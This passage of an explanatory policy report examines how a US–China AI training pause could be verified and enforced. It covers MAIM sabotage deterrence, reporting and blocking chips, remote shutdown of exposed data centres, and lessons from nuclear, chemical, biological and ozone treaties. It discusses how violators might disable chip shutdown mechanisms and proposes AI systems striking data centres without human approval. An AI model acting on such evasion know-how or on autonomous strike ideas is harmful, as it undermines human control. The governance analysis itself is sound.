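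Another option is to give the data to a body that both countries control, which would report only whether each had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off in principle. In practice, a country might fear that the body would favour its rival, or that the rival had infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead proposes a draft treaty under which the technical body gives the United States and China everything it learns, so that each can reach its own conclusion rather than rely on the body's verdict. Each government would then have to accept that its rival would see everything the body learned about it.

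Companies have begun to test methods that protect both sides' secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a live evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, designed to hide the evaluator's questions from the company and the company's model from the evaluator. Neither this evaluation nor the British pilot with Anthropic tested its method against a hostile government.

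Limits on how long inspectors keep data would reduce what a rival could learn from it with later software, but nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy. Inspectors also need old records to trace the computation behind a model's predecessors. The owner could keep the full log while the inspectors kept only a cryptographic commitment to it, but the inspectors would then depend on the owner to produce the log on request.

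Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he gives no figures. He says the results don't show that a whole agreement could withstand a state trying to extract secrets. A protocol can limit only what its own messages reveal, and such a state could ask many questions over several years and combine the answers with satellite images, hiring records and intercepted messages.

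## What a country can do once it detects a violation

Detection deters cheating only if the other country can respond to a violation in time and would want to. In the one-shot game with a 50% threshold, the rival always responded by racing. If it responded effectively only 60% of the time and inspectors caught 70% of violations, a cheating country would face a 42% risk of losing its advantage. Inspectors would have to catch 83% of violations to raise that risk to the 50% needed for deterrence.

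A response can come too late. Suppose inspectors find a secret programme after three months, the governments argue about the evidence for two, and the compliant country needs another two to restart its own. That seven-month delay would fit within the response window at the start of the pause in Gan's simulation, which is 12 months, but after two years the window shrinks to 5.7 months. A response can also hurt the responder more than the violation does, which is why the leader in the simulation would not restart during the first six months.

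### From inspections to force

| Response | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More inspections | Show how far the violation went and make another one harder | The violator can refuse, and keeps what it has learned |
| Resuming development | Stops the violator from building up a lead | Takes months, and restarts the race |
| Cutting off chips or market access | Slows the growth of the violator's computing power and costs it money | Leaves its existing chips running, and hurts the responder's own exporters |
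| Sabotage | Delays a training run | The violator can repair the damage or retaliate |
| Force | Destroys data centres or their power supply | Could start a war between nuclear powers |

The milder responses suit slow violations. A country that exceeds a cap slightly each year has reason to fear losing future chip deliveries, but one that already holds 29,000 chips for a 100-day run can finish before the loss matters. To stop that run, the other country has to interrupt the computation. Even force may fail if the developer has already copied the model elsewhere.

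### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a country threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas under the nuclear doctrine it threatens to retaliate after an attack.

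The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) starts from the claim that the first country to control superintelligence could dominate the others. Its rivals would therefore watch its progress and attack before it got there. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the possible attacks, from cyberattacks on data centres to military strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. According to the argument, no country would bid for dominance because it would expect such an attack. MAIM needs no treaty, so it could support a training agreement or replace one.

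AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that governments may not detect a rival's bid for superintelligence in time, or may mistake something else for one. Intelligence agencies can monitor chips and buildings, but this might not reveal a better algorithm. American officials said the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. A government that feared being sabotaged by mistake might attack first.

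Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of this. According to AI Frontiers, they wanted states to learn to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, communicate with each other, and build data centres in remote places where an attack would not endanger civilians. They expected AI-assisted verification to help if development later became less centralised, but AI Frontiers argues that those tools may not exist when governments need them.

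In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would sit by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Threats of sabotage are therefore likely anyway, and the practical task is to make them more stable. This is a good reason to prepare for such threats, but it doesn't show that a government would detect the right project in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that plans to destroy a rogue data centre assume there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can observe and interrupt before it is too late.

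*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if governments share certain beliefs, above all that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war. It also argues that the deterrence is likely to be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving. The paper does not settle whether MAIM or an unrestrained race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. An agreement with declared data centres and a fixed limit on training would make observation easier because each government would know what its rival regarded as a violation.

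### Chips that report and chips that block

Countries could interrupt computation less violently by building the means to do so into the chips. Proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would attach a second processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor could produce verifiable reports of what the chip had done, or stop it from doing certain things.

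*Part III* of a series on flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement. In the first, the chips only report what they run. Owners can run anything, but other countries expect proof of what was run and will retaliate by other means if the proof stops. In the second, the chips block prohibited work, for example by preventing the training of a model above a compute threshold unless it passes safety checks. Changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from all or most of the parties, so no country can switch them off on its own.

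To see which agreement is more stable, Aarne and Petrie ask how much a country gains by defecting first. In their model, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each country, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. W is the value of winning, d is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and v is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't. Cheating does not pay if

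W × (1 − d) × v < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 (W) and the risk of catastrophe is 10% (d), the agreement is stable as long as a cheater's chance of winning (v) is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, that limit falls to 56%, but a 33% risk of catastrophe would raise it back to about 75%. Above a certain risk of catastrophe, a country gains nothing by cheating even if it is sure to win. The paper gives that threshold as 1/W, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/W, which is one third when W is 1.5.

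Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the first limit would fall from 74% to 68%, because racing would be less frightening.

Aarne and Petrie think that reporting chips would usually give the first defector a smaller advantage than blocking chips would, even though blocking chips look safer. When reporting chips reveal a violation, the other country can immediately use its own chips without restriction, which keeps v close to 50%. If a country secretly gets around blocking chips, its rival's chips may stay locked for some time. Suppose v is 60% with reporting chips and 80% with blocking chips. With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, cheating is worth 0.81 in the first case and 1.08 in the second, so only the reporting chips deter it.

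Even if blocking chips resisted the attack, the parties would still have to look for tampering and punish it. Without a penalty for failed attempts, a country would lose little by trying.

Reporting chips become the worse option if a very short violation could be decisive, because a country might win or cause a catastrophe before anyone reacted. Since the reports could arrive almost immediately, Aarne and Petrie think the violation would have to succeed within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. Reporting chips also leave both countries with a large stock of unrestricted computing power, so a very fast race could follow if the agreement broke down.

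Chips could also require a regularly renewed operating licence. If each bloc could refuse to renew the other's licences, a bloc that was falling behind could threaten to do so unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a less explosive version of MAIM.

### What the chips would have to withstand

All these designs depend on security that doesn't exist yet. Companies built today's security processors for commercial customers and didn't design them to resist the government of the country where the processors operate. Each side may also fear that the processors contain hidden functions, a problem that also complicates a jointly trusted data centre. Two blocs could each supply a processor and have the chip shut down if the processors gave different results, but both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around them.

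Inspectors would have to watch the factories as well. If they took apart one finished device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if 1,000 were compromised, but only a 10% chance if 100 were. Sampling therefore protects better against a large secret training run than against theft of a powerful model, which may take only one compromised device.

Aarne and Petrie expect inspectors to need a registry of chips and random visits even if the design is sound, because at first no enclosure would be safe from an owner with unlimited time and access. Older chips without the second processor would also need oversight. If every party had to sign software updates, a country that found a flaw could exploit it and then refuse to sign the fix.

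### Plan A's exposed data centres

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, combines remote shutdown with the threat of destruction. The United States would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government. If China detected an American violation, it would stop the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia, and the United States could do the same to China's in Canada. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the data centres are meant to be in third countries so that they can be destroyed without bloodshed or starting a world war.

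This improves on MAIM because the responder doesn't have to attack its rival's territory. A government could also stop the messages while it checked the evidence, since that would be reversible, unlike bombing. But the plan also makes a fast response more necessary. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year without the extra compute would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. By then, a violation that succeeded within hours would be much easier to imagine than it was for Aarne and Petrie.

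Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that governments could detect a violation quickly enough, or destroy the data centres before the violator disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent its model elsewhere. Its biggest doubt is whether governments would choose to destroy them. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return. Both countries would fall back on older chips kept in storage, of which China has far fewer. China's computing power would drop from more than half of America's to a tenth. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of their economies.

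A government would need to be very worried to accept the losses from destruction. Suppose it expected to lose 30% of everything it valued. If it was 50% sure that a violation had occurred, and thought a real violation would lead to total disaster 40% of the time, acting would avert at most a 20% chance of disaster. That isn't enough to justify a 30% loss, so the government would do better to hold back, and its rival might work this out in advance.

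Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible but leave no time to check for a false alarm. Forethought prefers to begin by limiting chips and let software improve slowly, so that there is less computing power to destroy.

### Rules for disagreement and the will to continue

One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it has detailed terms for destruction but almost none for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while in use. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi gives way. The critic thinks governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without a better procedure. They might also fear that a rival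 would trigger the destruction for other reasons, such as its own economy depending less on AI.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks open research and the threat of destruction would already be a significant improvement on no agreement. The critic doubts that any procedure could satisfy both Washington and Beijing, since neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

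Friedman objects more broadly that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule, but can't give either country a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also thinks that exposed data centres could invite a first strike. Nuclear weapons deter partly because enough would survive an attack to strike back, whereas a government that expected to lose its data centres would be tempted to act first. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the agreement probably wouldn't last, citing New START and the nuclear deal with Iran, and treats this as a reason to finish the necessary safety work within a decade or two.

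Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, and concessions that each country could reverse, along with withdrawal periods and third-party dispute resolution. A withdrawal period would give each country warning if the other no longer wanted to continue, though it wouldn't make either want to stay.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

A government can detect incoming missiles with radar, but the critic of the AI Futures Project points out that identifying an AI violation might depend on the judgement of experts who disagree. American agencies disagreed in this way over Soviet underground nuclear tests.

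A government can ask for an inspection on much weaker evidence than it needs to justify a race. Suppose its payoff is 3 if both countries restrain themselves, 1 if they race, and 0 if it waits while its rival cheats. After an alarm, racing is better than waiting only if the government is more than 67% sure that its rival cheated. If a quick inspection could settle the question but lowered its payoff by 0.1, inspecting would be the best choice whenever the government was between 10% and 95% sure. With O'Neill's improved test, the government was 50% sure after an alarm, so it should inspect. This works only if the inspection can finish within the response window.

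Some responses don't require anyone to prove guilt. Suppose a country reports that it has lost 5,000 chips, which may be true or may hide a secret site. If the chips need operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing to renew the licences for those 5,000. An honest country would lose nothing, because it no longer has the chips. But the parties would have to choose carefully who issues licences. To guard against abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, but a violator among those states could then license its own chips.

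Governments would probably insist on judging for themselves whether a rival had cheated. They might still let an outside panel rule, within a fixed number of days, on narrow facts such as whether a seal was broken or how many chips were missing. Each government could then choose from a list of permitted responses, starting with extra inspections. AI Frontiers also calls for clear thresholds for action under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). But precise thresholds may let a country cheat while staying just below them.

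A small violation need not end the agreement. Aarne and Petrie assume in their model that any detected violation ends it, but they say that in practice a violator could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. Rebuilding trust is harder after inspectors find a secret data centre, because there may be others. For disputes about the rules in blocking chips, they propose requiring every approver's signature for a new rule, but only a majority to extend existing rules when they expire. A disagreement would then leave the old rules in force. If the United States and China were the only approvers, however, a majority would require both, so either could let the rules lapse.

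Agreeing on consequences in advance would make it harder for a government to claim doubts about the evidence once it saw how much a response would hurt it, or to use a minor violation as an excuse to cripple a rival's economy. If the countries in the opening example had already agreed on the standard of evidence and the response, they could also avoid most of the two months of argument. Detection and restarting would then take five months, which fits within the 5.7 months that remain after two years of Gan's pause.

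## How agreements among many countries have been verified

Two governments can agree between themselves on what counts as evidence and how to respond to it. When many countries join an agreement, they usually need a common body to gather the evidence, and often they have not created one. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Under some others, members could raise concerns or report on themselves, but nobody checked the reports. Countries concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

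### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, all but five members promise never to build nuclear weapons. The members that make this promise may still use uranium and plutonium to generate electricity. They declare this material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors take measurements, check the accounts, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards.

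Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how soon they must detect the loss. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It also estimates the "conversion time" a well-prepared country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The earlier 2001 edition gives target detection times based on these estimates.

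| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Target detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. It makes up at least 20% of highly enriched uranium and less than 20% of low-enriched uranium.

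For plutonium metal, the IAEA's target time for detecting a diversion is longer than the time needed to turn the metal into bomb parts. A country that took 8 kg the day after a monthly inspection could have the parts ready almost three weeks before the next one, though it would still have to assemble the bomb. The IAEA set a longer target for countries where it had already concluded there was no undeclared material.

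The 2001 edition also gives the error rates that the IAEA used when it checked accounts statistically. It aimed for a 90% chance of detection where it wanted a high probability and 20% where a low one would do, and usually kept false alarms to 5% or less. Inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At an honest plant, the result would be zero if measurements were perfect, but real measurements have errors. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and the standard error of the result is 1% of that, or 8 kg. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then have only a 26% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity. To reach 90%, the inspectors would need to cut the error to about 2.7 kg, or a third of 1%. At large plants, inspectors therefore also need seals, cameras and surprise visits to detect losses that accounting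 can miss. Compute accounting has the same weakness, and in the earlier example it left 4% of the data centre's capacity unexplained.

An AI agreement could define its own significant quantity in FLOP and set inspection intervals to match, but it would have to keep revising both because the computation needed to train a given model may fall by two-thirds in a year. The IAEA's significant quantities and conversion times, by contrast, are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of its glossary.

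### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Safeguards could work as designed and still miss a weapons programme, because for decades inspectors looked only at what countries declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that they saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was doing secret weapons work in other buildings there.

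Baute (2004) writes in *Timeline IRAQ* that Iraq's programme went undetected for a decade. He blames the whole international community for assuming that NPT members would keep their promises and for not asking the IAEA to look for undeclared activities.

After Iraq lost the war, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear programme and admit inspectors. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in weapons. As Thorne describes, the first team found stripped buildings, burned records, and rubble scattered to cover traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, another site, they noticed an enormous electricity supply that didn't fit Iraq's claim to be making transformers there. Just after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These were magnets for enriching uranium by a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World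 War.

The second team went to a military camp where Iraq had taken the equipment, but the Iraqis kept the inspectors out for three days while moving it. The inspectors then arrived at another camp without warning. Two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate, and two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. Under the threat of tighter sanctions, Iraq then admitted to three enrichment methods and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. That is about 40 significant quantities, since the IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one. In September another team seized documents about bomb design, and Iraqi officials trapped the inspectors in a car park for days, trying to get the documents back.

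The inspectors succeeded because they had intelligence from other governments and could go almost anywhere in a defeated country. No party to an AI agreement would accept such terms voluntarily. Even under those terms, Iraq handed over many important documents only in August 1995, after the general who had supervised its weapons programmes left the country.

Accurate findings did not prevent the invasion of Iraq, either. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that 247 inspections at 147 sites had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States invaded later that month. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, concludes that inspections work and have no substitute. He had an interest in saying so, but later searches by the American-led Iraq Survey Group supported the IAEA's assessment.

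### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their safeguards agreements. Countries that accept it must give the IAEA more information and let inspectors into more places. Baker notes that these countries also declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear ones, and that inspectors can investigate a suspected site with much less political difficulty. Baute thinks Iraq couldn't have hidden most of its work at Tuwaitha under these rules. In Iraq, inspectors also learned to detect traces of enrichment by wiping surfaces with a cloth and analysing the particles.

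The Additional Protocol is voluntary. The IAEA reported that in 2024, 182 countries had safeguards agreements covering all their nuclear material, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of those 137, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, which means it had also found no sign of undeclared material. For another 61, it could conclude only that the declared material was in peaceful use. So 27 years after the protocol's adoption, the IAEA offered its strongest assurance for about 41% of the countries with full safeguards. By mid-2025, it counted 138 countries with both agreements.

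Baker finds that the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared nuclear facilities, although each country involved gave up its weapons programme or was found out before it had a bomb. South Africa did build bombs, before it joined the NPT. According to SIPRI (2023), it secretly dismantled its seven nuclear devices by 1991 and disclosed them voluntarily in 1993. Inspectors then had the much easier task of checking the account of a government that wanted to be believed.

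### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites since the early 1990s. Both had developed uranium enrichment outside international safeguards, largely under military governments. In the 1980s their elected presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, to verify that all their nuclear work was peaceful.

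Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian sites, and vice versa. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) explains that the inspectors work in their own countries' nuclear industries and join the agency only for particular missions, so they understand what they are inspecting. Each country appoints two of the governing commission's four members and provides half of the 12-member secretariat, and the two top posts alternate between the countries every year.

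In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check that plants matched their declared designs. It found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement. ABACC reports that it carried out 119 inspections at 75 facilities in 2025.

ABACC also works alongside the IAEA, which applies full safeguards in Argentina and Brazil under an agreement that took effect in 1994. The two bodies carry out joint inspections. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, the IAEA would refer a violation by either country to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's involvement gives other countries some protection if Argentina and Brazil ever decide to overlook each other's violations.

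The United States and China could use a similar arrangement, checking each other's data centres while an international body confirmed the results for everyone else. But an engineer who inspected a rival's data centre might take home training methods worth billions of dollars. That risk is a much bigger obstacle if the inspector normally works for a competing company. Argentina and Brazil had also largely ended their nuclear rivalry before the inspections began, so ABACC is better evidence that mutual inspection can preserve trust than that it can create it.

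### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans a whole class of weapons. Members declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then verifies that they destroy the weapons and either destroy the factories or convert them to peaceful use. By the summer of 2023, members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they declared on joining. The United Nations (2025) describes this as the verified elimination of "all declared" stockpiles.

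The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants, because a government could use some of them to make weapons. It planned 200 of these inspections for each of 2024 and 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. A similar programme might suit commercial data centres, which also do mostly permitted work.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, while the United States was threatening air strikes. It declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a blog about the Middle East. The declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and the OPCW verified that the declared factories were dismantled. This removed a large arsenal during a civil war, but it didn't show that Syria had declared everything.

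Syria had not declared all of its chemical weapons. Members suspended its voting rights in April 2021, according to FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new government began working with the inspectors, who now had 26 declared sites to deal with and information about more than 100 others, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). In May, the OPCW (2026) was still listing gaps and discrepancies in the original declaration in its 152nd monthly report. That month it also reported finding chemical bombs and rockets that Assad's government had never disclosed (Devdiscourse's *Syria Uncovers Undeclared Chemical Weapons Stockpiles* (2026)). The inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years, but they learned much of what was missing only once a new government cooperated.

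The convention allows challenge inspections, but no member has ever requested one. In 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines why the United States, if it knew enough to choose targets, didn't request an inspection instead. A government that requests an inspection may expose its sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, it has helped the country it accused. The OPCW's staff can't request one themselves. Their director-general told members in October 2025 that the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW (2025)).

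The right to request a challenge inspection adds little to deterrence if countries are unlikely to use it. If an inspection had an 80% chance of exposing a violation, but the chance that any country would request one was 10%, a violator would face an 8% risk of exposure. More skilled and better-equipped inspectors could raise that risk to at most 10%, because they could inspect only if a country asked.

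### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without a verification system. It has no inspectorate and, as Wasil and colleagues note, relies on promises and on information that members share voluntarily.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments formally responsible for the treaty, but it expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many at an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but no inspector had the right to visit the plant. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin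 acknowledged the programme in 1992.

So the programme stayed mostly secret for well over a decade, even though it was far larger than any hidden AI project is likely to be. This should lower expectations of whistleblowers in a closed society. If each of the 30,000 employees had a 1% chance a year of speaking out, as in the earlier example, someone would almost certainly have done so within days. Either the individual chance was far lower, or people who talked couldn't reach anyone who could act on what they said.

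Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The talks failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that visits would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk, another example of the trade-off between transparency and security. In 2022 members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, which still has no standing verification system, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review.

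Chemical weapons inspectors had large stocks to count. Biological weapons are harder to verify because a small culture of bacteria can grow into a large one in days, and the same equipment makes vaccines. Trained AI models pose a similar problem to bacteria, because one copy is enough to make more. The chips used for training are more like chemical stocks and factories, which is one reason to base verification on them.

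### How scientists found the CFC-11 emissions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of detecting violations without inspectors. Governments report their own production and trade each year, and no international inspector visits factories to check. One of the banned chemicals is CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. From 2006 on, reported production was close to zero, and the worldwide ban took full effect in 2010.

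Two scientific networks, one run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the other by an international group of researchers, measure CFC-11 in the air at remote sites. The gas breaks down slowly and at a roughly known rate, so scientists can work out how much people must be releasing:

emissions = natural loss − observed fall in the atmosphere

The atmosphere might contain about 5.5 million tonnes of a gas and lose 2% of it, or 110,000 tonnes, in a year. If the total fell by only 45,000 tonnes, someone must have released 65,000 tonnes that year.

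In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere about half as fast as before 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Old foam leaks CFC-11, but such a rise was hard to explain without new production. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, and air samples from Hawaii suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia.

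A year later, also in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source with measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions. The researchers traced the air backwards in weather models and found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. They could not trace the rest because the stations were too far from other possible sources.

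The air samples could identify a region but not a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, supplied some of the missing detail in 2018, when staff at 18 Chinese companies told its researchers they were using CFC-11. The Chinese government announced inspections and a crackdown on illegal producers. Montzka and colleagues later found that global emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Other measurements showed that emissions from eastern China had also dropped back.

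Detection worked because CFC-11 has no natural source, lasts for decades and spreads around the world, so scientists could measure it from outside the country without anyone's consent. The reported figure was close to zero, so a large unexplained source was easy to recognise. More than one group could check the result, and Beijing could not plausibly dismiss all of them as hostile intelligence agencies.

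Computation leaves no such trace. A hidden data centre gives off heat and uses electricity, but so do factories and permitted data centres. Detection this slow would also come too late for AI. About six years passed between the start of the rise and the first published evidence of it, which was soon enough for the ozone layer because the damage built up slowly. In Gan's main example, the response window is never longer than a year. China also had little reason to defend small companies that were breaking its own laws, especially when legal substitutes existed. It might behave differently if the violator were a state project to win an AI race.

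### A proposed inspection body for AI

Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, keep a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 about 60 people spent two days using it to study AI governance. One of the results is a proposal for an international AI inspectorate, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

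One study examined 99 verification mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties did the inspecting themselves in 95% of cases in bilateral treaties, while an institution did it in 47% of cases in treaties with more members. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. *Who Watches?*, a sister study of the same data by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that institutions were responsible for nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, although they ran only 21% of all mechanisms.

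Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, organised like the OPCW. The inspectorate would mainly carry out continuous monitoring, modelled on the worldwide sensor network that detects nuclear tests. It would collect electricity data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use, and readings that data centres supplied voluntarily. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites, and would also make visits when the data looked unusual or a member asked.

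The most original part is an automatic trigger. If the monitoring data showed a large enough anomaly in computing, an inspection would follow without any country having to accuse another. The trigger is designed to address the fact that challenge inspections have gone unused, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute to governments' reluctance to accuse a country that a great power protects.

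The trigger would solve that problem only if the host then let inspectors in, which Iraq often refused to do. It could also produce false alarms. If the network assessed 1,000 data centres once a month and wrongly flagged 1% of them each time, it would order 120 unnecessary inspections a year, more than half the number that the OPCW planned for the world's chemical industry. The proposal leaves the size of anomaly that should trigger an inspection to later work. A country would also not volunteer readings from a hidden site, so the trigger would probably work better at declared data centres.

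Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the analogy. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors can test for a substance. A fixed compute threshold would avoid some of this difficulty. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI changes every six to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need constant revision. The researchers also set aside the question of whether the United States and China would agree to such a treaty.

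The data also record only what treaties provided for, so they can show that large treaties tend to use institutions but not whether those institutions catch more violations. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, have been available for decades, but no country has used them.

### Which agreements lasted

| Case | What members declared | Who checked | What the checks missed | What followed |
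|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT: Iraq before 1991 | Some nuclear material and part of Tuwaitha | IAEA | A weapons programme, for a decade | Inspections after a war, then the Additional Protocol |
| Argentina and Brazil | All nuclear material | Each other, and the IAEA | Nothing known | Inspections continue |
| Chemical convention: Syria | 41 facilities at first | OPCW | Munitions, and possibly more than 100 sites | Loss of voting rights, then cooperation under a new government |
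| Biological convention: Soviet Union | Nothing compulsory | Nobody | A programme with tens of thousands of staff | Defections, and an admission in 1992 |
| Montreal Protocol: CFC-11 | Almost no production | Independent scientists | The first years of new emissions | A Chinese crackdown, and lower emissions |

Compliance lasted, or quickly returned, where the government had little to gain from cheating. Argentina and Brazil no longer wanted an arms race, and China could do without CFC-11. Evidence that didn't come from the suspected country, such as air samples or another government's intelligence, also helped. The worst failures came where inspectors had to rely on a country's own declaration, or where there were no inspectors. Regular inspections that nobody has to request also seem to help, since they don't require one government to accuse another.

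There are too few cases to show which of these features matters most, and the features often occur together. Even if five similar agreements had all held, the true failure rate could still be high. If each had a 45% chance of failing, all five would hold about 5% of the time. An agreement may also look successful because nobody has found the violations, as the Biological Weapons Convention did to many people for years.

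Countries also choose which agreements to sign. Wan and colleagues think that strict verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. If so, governments that accept inspectors are already more likely to comply than those that refuse them, and some of the compliance attributed to inspections results from the political conditions that made them possible. Rivals still racing could adopt the same inspections in an AI agreement and get much less compliance.

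## Which countries must take part

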